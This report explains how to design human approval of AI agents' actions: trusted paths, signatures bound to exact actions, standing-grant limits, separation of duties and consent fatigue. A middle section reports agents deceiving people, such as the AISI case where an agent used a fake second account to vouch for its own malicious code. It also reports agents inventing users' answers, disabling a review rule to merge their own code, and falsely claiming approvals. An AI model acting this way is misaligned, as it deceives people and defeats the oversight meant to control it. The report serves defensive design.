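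## Securing the channel and tying the answer to one action

Even if an approver reads an accurate card, understands it and refuses, the action may still go ahead if the agent can answer the card itself, or if the program accepts an answer the approver gave earlier to a different request. A trusted path stops the agent from answering for the approver. It connects the approver to a trusted program, and the agent can't imitate the connection, alter it or answer through it. Binding ties each approval to one exact action, so the program can't accept it for another.

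### The trusted path

Operating systems had this problem long before agents did. Any program can draw a convincing copy of a login screen and collect the password. Windows can therefore require people to press Ctrl+Alt+Delete before they sign in. Windows handles that key combination itself instead of passing it to ordinary programs, so the screen that follows is genuine. But like the banks' security pictures, this protects only people who notice when it is missing.

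Windows requires less of the user when a program requests administrator rights. By default, it dims the screen and shows the prompt on a separate desktop, where ordinary programs can neither draw nor click. A program can still draw an imitation in its own window, but clicking on the imitation grants no rights. An approval dialog for an agent can work the same way.

Many coding agents run in a terminal, where the agent's output and the approval prompt appear in the same stream of text. Weng considers the trusted path weakest there, especially on a shared machine, and strongest when the approval travels over a separate channel. Weng assumes a trusted path exists and doesn't build one in the prototype.

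The approver's phone is the usual separate channel. Moving the answer to a phone isn't enough if the agent still writes the message shown there, because the person would again be approving the agent's description of the action.

### Four ways to say yes

Kodathala and colleagues judge an approval method by what an agent could do with everything it can access, including its memory and tools, any chat it can write in, the machine it runs on and any passwords stored there.

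The weakest form of approval is a "yes" in the agent's own chat. The agent writes the question and reads the answer, and anyone who can post there can reply. Kodathala and colleagues cite a red-team exercise in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, not from the agent's owner.

A one-time code from a phone is harder to guess, but users often type it into the chat, where the agent can read it. The code also isn't tied to a particular action, so if the bakery's owner supplies one for a £640 flour payment, the agent can use it for a different payment. And if the secret that generates the codes is on the agent's machine, the agent can produce codes without asking anyone.

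A dialog drawn by trusted software on the same machine avoids both problems, as long as the agent can't take over the machine.

A passkey on a phone avoids these problems even if the agent takes over the machine. The private key stays on the phone. After the owner confirms with a fingerprint, face or PIN, the phone uses the key to sign a value called a challenge. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can use the public key to sign another challenge.

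| Method | Can the agent read the answer? | Can it imitate the request? | Can it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | Yes | It writes the request itself | Yes |
| One-time code | Yes, if the user types it in the chat | Yes, and a real code typed in reply will work | With a code from the user or the stored secret |
| Trusted dialog on the same machine | Only by taking over the machine | Yes, but a click on the copy approves nothing | Only by taking over the machine |
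| Passkey on a phone | Perhaps, but the signature is no use for another action | Yes, but a tap on the copy signs nothing | Only by taking over the phone |

Where the key is stored matters more than which technology it uses. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a passkey on the agent's own machine is not independent of the agent. Passkeys that synchronise between a phone and a laptop also need care, because syncing can put a copy of the key on the agent's machine.

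### How binding works

If the bakery's agent asked to pay the flour supplier £640, Kodathala and colleagues' ASU program would proceed as follows:

1. It puts the tool call into a standard form that records the tool, every argument and its type, every recipient, the user, the session and an expiry time.
2. It calculates the form's digest, or hash, which would be different if the payment were £641.
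3. It stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number. The agent doesn't receive the card or the challenge.
4. The owner's phone shows the card. If the owner agrees, the phone signs a challenge calculated from the digest.
5. ASU checks the signature against the owner's public key and stores it as a receipt.
6. When the agent returns with the reference number, ASU marks the approval as used and runs the call it stored. It does this so that two simultaneous attempts can't both succeed.

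The challenge is

*c* = H(*tag*, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*),

where H is the hash function, *tag* is a fixed label for this kind of approval, *h* is the digest of the action, *id* is the reference number and *n* is a random number used only once. If the owner also gives a standing grant, *g* is the digest of its terms, and otherwise it is empty. The phone's signature therefore covers this action, this request and any wider permission that comes with it.

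In the last step, ASU runs only its stored copy of the arguments, and it refuses to run anything if the agent sends different ones. If it relied on the signature alone, it could verify the signature correctly and then run whatever arguments the agent sent with it.

Every program that calculates the digest must also use the same standard form. A similar approval design from Microsoft writes decimal numbers the way Python does. Kodathala and colleagues tried five numbers, and three would have produced a different digest in a checker written in another language. The mismatch would block a legitimate action rather than let a different one through, but people tend to switch off safeguards that block good requests for no visible reason.

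Binding adds almost no delay. On a laptop, ASU typically took 3.5 milliseconds to respond to a call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the signature, not counting network delays and the person's response time.

Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with an approval that covered a whole run or session. Under the broader approval, a simulated agent succeeded every time it tried to change the arguments after approval, use one approval to make an $80 payment twice, or redirect a file link. ASU stopped all of these attempts. The researchers call the result expected, since an approval that doesn't name an action can't exclude other actions. ASU is useful in practice because its protection against these attacks, which begin after the approver has answered, doesn't depend on how careful the approver was.

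### Changes outside the approved call

A tool call can stay the same while its effect changes. If the bakery's owner approves a script that pays every supplier on a list, and someone then edits the list, the script and its digest are unchanged but the money goes elsewhere. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) addresses this by extending the binding from the approved file to the files it refers to.

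The data that an action affects can also change after the owner approves it. The owner might approve cancelling an order for ten sacks of flour, and a colleague might add forty more before the cancellation runs. The system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) issues a signed permission to perform an action once, and that permission lapses if the target, the value or the state of the data has changed.

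Binding an approval to more things makes it safer but also easier to invalidate. In a busy shared folder, an approval that lapses after any edit could lead to many repeat requests. It makes sense to bind only the files that determine what the action does, such as the supplier list.

### The European payment rule

European banks already have to tie payment approvals to the details of the payment, a requirement that Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls dynamic linking. Where it applies, the bank or other payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. Under Article 4, the provider may accept each code only once.

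The rule specifies the result but not the method. Someone asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) whether a code could include only the digits of an account number, because some devices can't accept letters. The EBA answered that the code could include a meaningful part of the number, or none of it, as long as the provider meets Article 5's requirements.

A payer can also approve many payments with one code, which must be specific to the total amount and the named payees. According to a question submitted to the EBA, one batch may contain thousands of account numbers, and nobody can check a list that long on a phone.

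The wording on batches also shows why agents need a stricter version. Suppose the bakery's owner approves £1,000 for the flour supplier and the dairy together. Moving £300 from one to the other changes neither the total nor the list of payees, so a code based only on those would still be valid. A digest of the complete call would change, as it would if an agent altered the text of an email or the frequency of a payment, neither of which Article 5 mentions.

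### What existing software does

Kodathala and colleagues audited October 2026 versions of ten runtimes, the frameworks and tools developers use to run agents. They ran tests on nine and read the published code of the tenth, OpenClaw. To test binding, they tried to change an action between its approval and its execution. A runtime passed if neither a program that could resume the paused run nor one that could edit its saved data could change the action. Of the eight cases in which they could measure binding, three passed, one was partial and four failed.

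| Approval mechanism | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | Rejects a resumed run if the arguments have changed |
| AutoGen, approval of code | Pass | Runs exactly the approved code |
| Model Context Protocol | Pass | Keeps the arguments on the server |
| Google ADK | Partial | A program that can edit the saved session can change the arguments |
| LangGraph | Fail | Runs whatever arguments are in the saved state |
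| Agno | Fail | Runs whatever arguments are in the saved state |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | Takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI, approval before a tool call | Fail (low severity) | A later step in the program can change the arguments |

The severity of a failure depends on what the agent can access. An agent whose only tool sends email probably can't resume its own paused run or edit the saved state. A coding agent that can run commands on the same machine might be able to do both.

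Five of the runtimes also failed to limit an approval to one use. An approved action ran a second time after the researchers restored an earlier saved state, because the approval had no expiry or one-time number of its own. The researchers also read the software and found no runtime that produced a signed approval record an outsider could verify. Most store the approval as an unsigned note in the run's saved state, which would be weak evidence in a dispute about who approved a payment.

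Updating the software may not solve the problem. An earlier report found that actions could change after approval in Agno versions 2.5.6 to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues reproduced this in 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, although 3.1.3 blocked the simplest way of using an approval twice.

The audit covers the approval features as documented, and a careful developer can close many of the gaps, for example by resuming runs only from a trusted service. The researchers wrote test procedures for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor but didn't run them, so the audit leaves those tools out. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* mentions separate work on signed approval records for Claude Code and Codex that cover both the action and the policy in force. The audit's researchers have published their tests, so developers can run them on the version they use.

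### Payment and tool protocols

Protocols designed for payments did better. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, Google's Agent Payments Protocol rejected every attempt to disguise a payment's amount or redirect it to another payee. The protocol stores the amount as a single whole number, so there is no second figure to distort the calculation, and it identifies the payee by number, not name.

Microsoft's design was the strongest of those tested from other developers. Its digest covers the whole action, each approval works only once, and a language model's assessment can't replace human approval.

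In the Model Context Protocol, the arguments never leave the server, so no one on the agent's side can change them. But the answer to its approval form isn't tied to any action, so the user relies on the server to do what the form described.

None of this gives a bank or shop a common way to find out what a customer asked an agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is developing a framework for sharing this information.

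### The formal proof and its assumptions

Kodathala and colleagues' Tamarin analysis of ASU covers an unlimited number of sessions and models the agent as an attacker that chooses every tool call and sees every signature. The researchers stated 53 properties of ASU and several weaker designs, expecting some of the properties to be false, and Tamarin's results matched their expectations for all 53.

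The guarantee that no action runs without the person's approval depends on three assumptions:

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The person decides from the trusted facts on the card | The agent's explanation persuades them to approve an action they have misunderstood |
| Only the owner can register the first passkey for an account | The agent registers its own passkey and approves its own requests |
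| The page that asks for the signature shows the matching card | The person sees one action and signs another |

An approval can be used at most once even if all three assumptions fail. The guarantee that the owner's passkey signed the action that ran depends only on the assumption about registration, which ASU enforces by requiring a one-time token delivered outside the agent's reach.

The assumption about the page failed in the Bybit theft. A phone with a passkey is worse in one respect than the signers' hardware wallets, because it doesn't display the challenge at all. ASU serves the page from its own computer, so the agent can't change it, but anyone who took over that computer could. A firm should therefore give the computer that shows the cards at least as much protection as the accounts it guards.

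The weaker designs show what each part contributes. When the researchers removed the step that marks an approval as used, only the single-use guarantee failed. When the agent wrote the card, Tamarin could still prove that the phone signed the real action, but not that the person had approved it.

The proof applies to a model of the protocol, not to the 5,600 lines of code that implement it. The model also leaves out any free text that a standing grant lets the agent vary, so the proof does not cover what the agent writes in messages sent under such a grant.

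### Whether a second device helps

Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from approving on a phone. They compared ASU with a version that showed the same trusted card on the agent's own machine, without a phone or a signature. The two gave the same result in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated approver. The other three differed because only the phone version offered standing grants.

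The experiment's setup made its result almost inevitable. The simulated agents controlled their own words and tool calls but never the machine's display, so the dialog on that machine was as trustworthy as the phone. No test covered a compromised machine, which is the case a phone is meant to help with. The result shows that a dialog on the same machine is enough if the agent can't interfere with it. No people took part, so the experiment can't show whether people pay more attention to a request on a separate device.

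Kodathala and colleagues still see two reasons to use a second device. It keeps the decision out of reach of any code that takes over the agent's machine, and its signature lets someone else check later what the owner approved. They conclude that a phone is worth the trouble when either reason matters, but that it can't replace binding or a readable card.

The choice of approval method depends largely on where the agent runs. Approval by phone makes sense for a coding agent that runs commands on its owner's laptop, at least for actions that could do serious damage. If the agent runs on a provider's servers, the owner's laptop is already a separate machine, so a phone adds less. In either case, a firm whose auditors require proof of who approved a payment needs signatures.

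Article 9 of the European payment rules lets a customer authenticate on a multi-purpose device such as a phone, even if the payment starts on the same device. The provider must then use separate secure environments within the device and check that nobody has altered its software. An approval dialog on the agent's machine needs comparable protection, which an ordinary pop-up window lacks.

### Limits on a standing grant

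Binding every approval to a single action means asking the person every time, so most products also offer standing grants. A grant can be bound as tightly as a single approval if it fixes everything that doesn't need to vary. In ASU, the trusted program writes the grant from the action the person has just approved. Recipients, accounts, file locations and web addresses stay fixed, and only the amount and free text can vary, each up to a limit. Each grant covers one tool in one session and has a maximum number of uses, a total cap and an expiry time.

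Suppose the bakery's owner approves a £120 payment to the flour supplier and allows similar payments until six o'clock. The table shows how much a compromised agent could then pay without another approval card as the owner adds limits one at a time.

| Limits on the grant | Most the agent could pay |
|---|---|
| None, so any use of the payment tool is allowed | The whole balance, to anyone |
| Only the flour supplier's account, up to £120 a payment | The whole balance, but only to the supplier |
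| The same, and no more than five payments | £600 |
| The same, and no more than £400 in total | £400 |

The permission ends at six o'clock, even if the agent has spent only part of the £400. Fixing the payee may be the most valuable limit, because money paid to a genuine supplier by mistake can usually be recovered. It also leaves an outsider with little to gain, unless the outsider is the supplier.

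The effect of offering grants depends on how carefully the approver reads. In one simulated attack, the attacker tried to use a grant for routine status emails to reach a new recipient. Offering grants reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero when the approver read the main fields but sometimes missed a difference. It raised the rate from 30% to 70% when the approver often approved without reading, because one careless approval also covered later emails. These rates depend on assumptions about how people behave, but they suggest that a product should ask about a grant separately and show its limits, instead of offering it as another button beside "yes".

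Payment law similarly restricts standing permissions. Article 14 of the European regulation lets a provider skip authentication for later payments in a series if the amount and payee stay the same, but requires it when the payer sets up or changes the series. Article 13 applies the same approach to a payer's list of trusted payees but doesn't limit the amount, so it is a weaker model for agents.

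The EU's planned replacement for its current payment rules may restrict agents further. In *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (2026), Matt Berryman, who writes about payment authentication, examines the draft and argues that if an agent buys something because the customer asked for it, the customer triggered the payment, so it can't skip authentication as a merchant-initiated payment. A standing mandate to the merchant could still qualify, but a mandate to the agent would not. On this reading, the bakery could authorise the flour supplier to collect payments but couldn't use that route to let its agent pay whomever it chose. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the member states' governments adopted their position on the new rules on 29 October 2026. Parliament had yet to vote on that text in early November.

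### Payments split into small parts

Many systems require approval only for payments above a certain amount, which gives an agent a reason to stay below it. Kodathala and colleagues tested an agent that tried to move $500 by sending ten payments of $50 to a payee the user already knew. Without a limit on the combined amount, the agent always succeeded, because each payment was too small to require approval.

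ASU's default limit covers everything the user's agents do except reading, and allows five actions or $200 in ten minutes, whichever comes first. After four payments of $50, a fifth would bring the total to $250, so it needs a new approval, which no standing grant can supply. With payments of $20, the agent would reach the five-action limit after spending $100. The attack never succeeded with this limit in place.

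The limit also applies across grants. If the bakery's owner had given £400 grants for three suppliers, the agent could pay out £1,200 without exceeding any of them. A combined limit would interrupt it long before it reached that total.

A ten-minute window mainly limits how fast an agent can spend. If no other rule applied, an agent could send four payments of $50, wait ten minutes and send four more. It would reach $500 in a little over 20 minutes and could move about $1,200 an hour. A daily cap of $300 would stop it after six payments, however long it waited between them. A short window therefore works best with a longer-term cap that limits the total.

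European law limits payments made without authentication, using counters that don't reset with time. Under Article 16, a provider can skip authentication for an online payment of up to €30 if earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Article 11 sets similar limits for contactless payments, at €50 each and €150 in total. As worded, the totals include only previous payments, so a customer who has spent exactly €100 online could spend another €30 before having to authenticate. A program that approves an agent's actions should include the pending payment in the total.

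The trusted program must also keep the running total of spending itself. Google's payment protocol lets a user authorise a budget in advance, but it counts past spending only if the developer's software stores and supplies the record. In the tests, two payments that were each under the budget both went through when that record was missing.

When a limit forces an agent to ask for approval again, the approval card should show the whole series of requests. On its own, a fifth request for $50 looks as harmless as the first, but "fifth payment in ten minutes, $250 in total" gives the approver a reason to stop and check.

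## Checking who is asking and who should answer

A passkey can prove that a particular phone approved a £640 payment, but not that its owner was the right person to ask. Even if the approval card describes the payment accurately, the bakery's agent could send the request to the Saturday assistant, falsely say that the bookkeeper has already agreed, or cite the support of a colleague who doesn't exist. An approval process therefore also has to establish who is making a request and who is authorized to approve or reject it.

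### An invented reviewer

In July 2026, an AI agent invented a person to vouch for its own malicious code during a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran the exercise 122 times on simulated networks, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took actions on the live internet that AISI had not approved. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

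In the most serious case, the agent wrongly concluded that infecting real open-source software would help it complete the exercise. It submitted a change containing hidden malware and pressed the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve it. Sinan Can Demir, a student, warned on the project's page that the change was malicious. The agent denied this, then used a second account, in the name of an engineer in Germany, to agree that the code was clean. Willison (2026), a blogger who reproduces part of AISI's technical report, shows that the agent timed the second account's post to look independent. The agent then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

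Demir told Reuters, in a report carried by Carrier Management (2026), that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he ran the code in an isolated environment and had Claude help him examine it. He stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change for security reasons. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

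AISI's summary credits a human maintainer with catching the code, while press reports give the student a large part in it. The difference matters because the agent had not chosen Demir and could not stop him from commenting. Nobody else can see or comment on an approval card sent to one person's phone.

The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, though agents also broke the rules in runs without that fault. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and AISI can't say whether this agent knew the people were real. The maintainer was an outsider, not the agent's overseer. The incident shows that a model can invent a supporter to influence an approver, but not how likely an agent is to try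 this on its own user.

Experts disagree about how to interpret it. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, was more worried that agents from several developers had chosen unauthorised routes when these looked useful. Mitchell's point explains why the agent was attacking something, but it explains less well why the agent chose deception when a person stood in its way, since nobody had told it to deceive people.

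The figures don't give a reliable rate either. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that 17 against two is only a count. AISI's run totals imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

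### Impersonation in payment fraud

Criminals have long used false identities to get payments approved. In a common version, called business email compromise, someone poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to transfer money. The FBI's complaint centre received reports of about $2.8 billion in losses from this kind of fraud in 2024.

In 2024, Hong Kong police made public a case at the engineering firm Arup that resembles the AISI incident. An employee received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer, and suspected a scam. But the employee then joined a video call with what looked like the officer and several colleagues, all of them fakes, and later transferred about HK$200 million ($25 million).

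Demir and the Arup employee were both suspicious at first, but became less so when other people seemed to agree. Demir could check by testing the code, whereas the people the employee saw on screen were themselves faked. An approval card should therefore leave out any endorsement the agent reports, unless a trusted program has confirmed who gave it and what they endorsed.

### Display names and proof of identity

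An impostor can also answer a request. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which 20 AI researchers tested agents that had email, chat accounts and control of their own virtual machines. One researcher changed their chat display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account was the same and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation, it accepted the name as proof. It then deleted its own memory and configuration files on request and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

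A researcher later impersonated the owner in the same way and had the agent email a false accusation about someone to all its contacts. These are individual cases collected by people who were trying to break the agents, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

Shapira and colleagues suggest giving the agent its owner's permanent account number so that it can recognise the owner in any channel. They note that this works only within one chat service. It also relies on the agent to make the check, and the agent in the exercise checked correctly in one channel but skipped the check in the next. A program outside the agent can apply the same check every time, accepting an approval only if it is signed with a key registered to the approver. The card can still show names and photographs, but the program should take them from the staff directory.

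The program should also record who started the task. The tests by Kodathala and colleagues include an agent that sends a message on its own initiative and labels it as the user's request. If the card shows "requested by the owner", the program should take that line from its record of the owner's instruction.

A signature proves that someone controls a key, but not that each key belongs to a different person. The AISI agent ran both the account that submitted the code and the account that endorsed it, and each could have had its own valid key. The bakery's owner should therefore register each employee's key in person.

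### Approvals that nobody gave

An agent can also claim that the right person has already agreed. During the AISI incident, the agent left a fake automated notice for other AI agents, saying that its malicious change was approved and only waiting to be merged.

False claims of this kind also occur in everyday work. In August 2026, the research lab Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat and others from Transluce's own staff. A language model judged each session, and a second model challenged the cases the first called severe.

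Transluce looked for overselling, in which an agent makes its work seem more complete or better checked than it is, and monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a review without the user's permission.

| Behaviour | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe cases | Transluce's sessions, severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

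In some of the severe cases, an agent falsely claimed that review agents had approved its work, but Transluce gives no separate rate for these claims. The conclusion describes the 1.8% as if it consisted of false claims about reviews and approvals, although the study's definition is much broader. One of its main examples is an agent that reported converting a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert.

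It would also depend on how many sessions required an approval, since, as Transluce notes, an agent can't evade a review that doesn't exist. One user's sessions accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules. Most of the public sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

In one session, an agent was supposed to interview the user and save the answers in a file that other agents would treat as final. The question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each one and recorded these choices as the user's decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

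In another session, the project's rules required one approving review before anyone could merge code into the main version. The agent switched off the requirement, merged its own code and switched the requirement back on, so anyone who looked at the settings afterwards would have found the rule in place. It had told the user only that the automated checks had passed and that it was merging.

Sometimes a real approval comes only after the agent has acted. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes a test in which an agent reported that it had "requested and obtained permission" from a named person to stop a group of computers. She had agreed only after the agent had stopped them. If asked whether she had approved it, she would truthfully have said yes, so a check on a claimed approval has to confirm that it came before the action, as well as who gave it.

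*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent's own log can't prove that a person approved an action, because the agent could write the same log whether or not the person approved it.

The paper recommends keeping a record that the agent does not write, such as the log of a gateway that every email must pass through. In its example, the gateway logged four emails and the agent logged only three. The gateway's log proves that the fourth email went out, but not that anyone approved it. To check that, an auditor also needs signed approvals, each matching one exact email and dated before that email was sent.

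### Separation of duties

Accountants deal with a similar problem through separation of duties, which divides a transaction among several people. A clerk who can both add suppliers and approve invoices could invent a supplier and pay it. Firms therefore give these jobs to different people, and often have a third person compare the payments with the bank statement.

Applied to agents, the principle means that whoever makes a request can't approve it. That rules out the agent, and it can also rule out the person who instructed it. That person is the natural approver for a small purchase. But if the bakery's bookkeeper tells the agent to pay the bookkeeper's own expenses, the owner should approve the payment. If the bookkeeper approved it, one person would control the payment and the agent would only add a step.

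The agent must also be unable to change the approval rules. In the Transluce case, the review requirement failed because the agent had permission to remove it. The list of approvers and the payment thresholds need the same protection as the bakery's bank account.

In accounting, this principle can fail when two employees collude to defeat a control designed to stop either of them alone. Agents can defeat such a control without colluding, because copies of one model may share the same blind spots or read the same planted instructions.

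### Agents that approve one another's work

Some firms have one agent write code and another review it. This is a separation of duties only if the reviewing agent's verdict goes directly to the program that allows or blocks the action. If the agent that wrote the code relays the verdict, it can report an approval that never happened.

Transluce found several such failures in systems where one agent coordinates others. One coordinating agent saw that a subordinate agent had failed, did the work itself and improperly marked it as a success. Others wrote entries in logs that only independent agents were supposed to edit. Agents also called code ready to merge without starting the required reviewers. Transluce found this harder to detect because nothing in the session looks false unless someone checks for the missing step.

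Communication between agents can spread a problem or contain it. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, an outsider persuaded an agent to follow rules in a document that the outsider could edit. The agent then shared the document with another agent without being asked. In a different case, one agent recognised that a researcher was manipulating another, and the two agreed on a safer policy. A second agent may therefore notice something useful, but its approval shouldn't count as human approval. The card should show "reviewed by an AI model" and the model's name.

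### Choosing the approver

If the agent chooses who answers, protection is only as good as the least careful approver. Suppose three people at a firm would catch 60%, 40% and 5% of harmful requests. If a program picks one of them at random for each request, they will catch 35% on average. An agent that has learned who rarely objects can reduce that to 5% by sending every harmful request to that person.

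The result is even worse if the agent can take a refused request to the next person. If the three people decide independently, the chance that they all refuse is 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.05, or 1.2%. The AISI agent did something similar when it also emailed a second developer and tried to influence the maintainer's AI coding tool. So one person's refusal has to end the request for everyone. If the agent submits a revised version, the card should show who refused the earlier one and why.

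The right approver also depends on the action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that permission at one step of a task does not carry over to the next. At the bakery, the bookkeeper might let the agent read staff records to prepare the payroll, but sending those records to an outside payroll service is a separate decision, which may be the owner's to make.

With these rules in place, the bakery's program could handle a request to pay £6,000 to a new oven supplier as follows:

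1. It records which person's instruction started the task and stores the exact payment.
2. It looks up who may approve a payment of this size to a new payee, using a list that the agent can't edit.
3. It removes anyone who made the request or would receive the money.
4. If the agent says that someone has already approved the payment, the program searches for a signed approval of this exact payment. If it finds none, it ignores the claim.
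5. It sends the card directly to the owner and the bookkeeper, and checks that each answer carries the right person's signature.
6. It shows neither of them the other's answer until both have decided, and pays only if both approve.

If one of them is away, the program turns to a deputy whom the owner named in advance. If the deadline passes without an answer, the program treats this as a refusal. Otherwise, an agent could gain from sending its request when nobody is likely to answer, such as on a Sunday night.

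### Whether two approvers are better than one

If each approver catches a share *c* of harmful requests and they decide independently, together they catch

1 − (1 − *c*)².

At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, adding a second approver raises the total to 25.4%. At the 60% rate of participants in Yan's experiment, it raises the total to 84%. A second approver is therefore useful when the first is attentive but does little to make up for inattention. False refusals also increase, since two people who each refuse 6% of harmless requests would together block almost 12%.

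These gains shrink if each person feels less need to act because the other could, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Two approvers are worse than one if sharing the decision lowers each person's catch rate from *c* to less than 1 − √(1 − *c*). That threshold is about 37% for someone who would catch 60% alone, and about 7% for someone who would catch 13.6%.

Hiding the first approver's answer keeps the second from simply following it, and recording each decision under the person's own name also helps. But neither measure gives the approvers independent evidence. Bybit's signers all approved the same theft because they relied on the same altered page. At the bakery, the bookkeeper could check the oven supplier's account number by phone while the owner checks the order against their own copy of the quote.

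If only the bookkeeper checks the account number, the owner won't catch a wrong one that the bookkeeper misses. For a very large payment, both should check the number, each using a source that the agent didn't supply.

### Delay and lack of knowledge

Two approvers also take longer than one. If each independently has an 80% chance of answering within an hour, the chance that both do is only 64%. People who find this too slow may lend each other their phones or ask for wider standing grants, and then no second person checks the request. It makes sense to require two people only for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as paying a new supplier a large sum or changing the list of approvers.

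Very small organisations can't separate duties internally. Someone who runs a bakery alone is both the requester and the only possible approver in the business. An outside accountant could approve the largest payments. A mandatory one-day wait before the first payment to any new account would give the owner time to reread the request without the agent pressing for an answer.

The person with the authority to approve an action may not know enough to judge it. The bakery's owner can decide whether to buy an oven, but probably not whether a database command is safe. In the AISI incident, Demir could test the suspicious code himself, but most approvers could not. An approval card should therefore offer an answer besides yes and no, such as "I can't judge this". The program would then send the request to a specialist on the firm's own list and show the approver that person's signed advice. If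 nobody on the list can judge the action, the program should refuse it.

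## Limiting the number of requests to prevent consent fatigue

The bakery's owner can study one approval card about a new oven, but not 200 a day. Consent fatigue is the decline in people's attention when they have to approve things repeatedly. An agent that asks often enough may get a harmful action approved without disguising it, because the approver has stopped reading.

### Why people stop reading requests

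People respond less and less to something that keeps happening without consequences, such as a ticking clock. Psychologists call this habituation. It is specific to the thing that repeats, so an approver can stop noticing approval cards while staying alert to everything else. Tiredness, by contrast, makes the approver read invoices and emails as badly as approval cards, and a night's sleep helps with all of them.

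Approvers may also stop reading requests because it isn't worth their time. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people using the ledger took a median of 33 seconds to judge a request. At that rate, if one request in 1,000 is harmful, an approver will spend about nine hours reading for each harmful request. That is worthwhile if a harmful request could empty a bank account, but not if the worst it could do is overwrite a draft.

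Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which could be due to tiredness, habituation, or having little reason to read requests that are almost always harmless. A break helps with tiredness, and changing how the approval card looks can interrupt habituation. To give people a reason to read the requests, the product has to stop sending most of the harmless ones.

### How people respond to browser warnings

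People often heed warnings that are usually right. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. The users had agreed to share data with the browser's maker and were browsing as usual, so the study avoided the artificial behaviour that laboratory studies can produce.

| Warning | Ignored in Firefox | Ignored in Chrome |
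|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Faulty security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the warnings about malicious software and phishing were correct. Certificate warnings, which appear when a site can't prove its identity, were less reliable because a badly configured server triggers the same warning as an attack. Earlier research had found such false alarms on a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites.

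Part of the gap between the browsers comes from how often they show warnings. Firefox remembers by default when a user accepts a faulty certificate, while Chrome at the time showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one faulty site but visits another nine times. That user ignores 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, despite making the same choices. The approval rate for an agent's requests can rise in the same way if the product repeats a question the user has already answered.

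Chrome's users were also quicker to dismiss the certificate warnings they saw most often. The most common warnings, for untrusted certificate issuers, made up 56.0% of the total, and users ignored them 81.8% of the time. Warnings for expired certificates made up 17.6%, and users ignored them 57.4% of the time. About half of the clicks to dismiss a warning came within 1.7 seconds for untrusted issuers and 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

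Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue, but users' expectations are another plausible explanation. A site whose certificate has an untrusted issuer shows the warning from the first visit, so its regular users expect it, whereas an expired certificate surprises users of a site that used to work.

### Habits from phones and websites

Android phones used to list an app's permissions before installation, and the user could only accept them all or cancel. About 90% of apps asked for at least one permission. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported on a survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25. In both, 17% of people looked at the permissions when installing an app. Ten of the laboratory participants had never noticed the list, and another ten knew about it but didn't look. Three of those who knew about it said they had stopped reading it. One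 participant had stopped worrying about apps that asked for her location because so many apps did.

Only 3% of the survey's respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allow. Some people may therefore have stopped reading the permission list because they learned little from it, and fewer requests alone would not have helped them.

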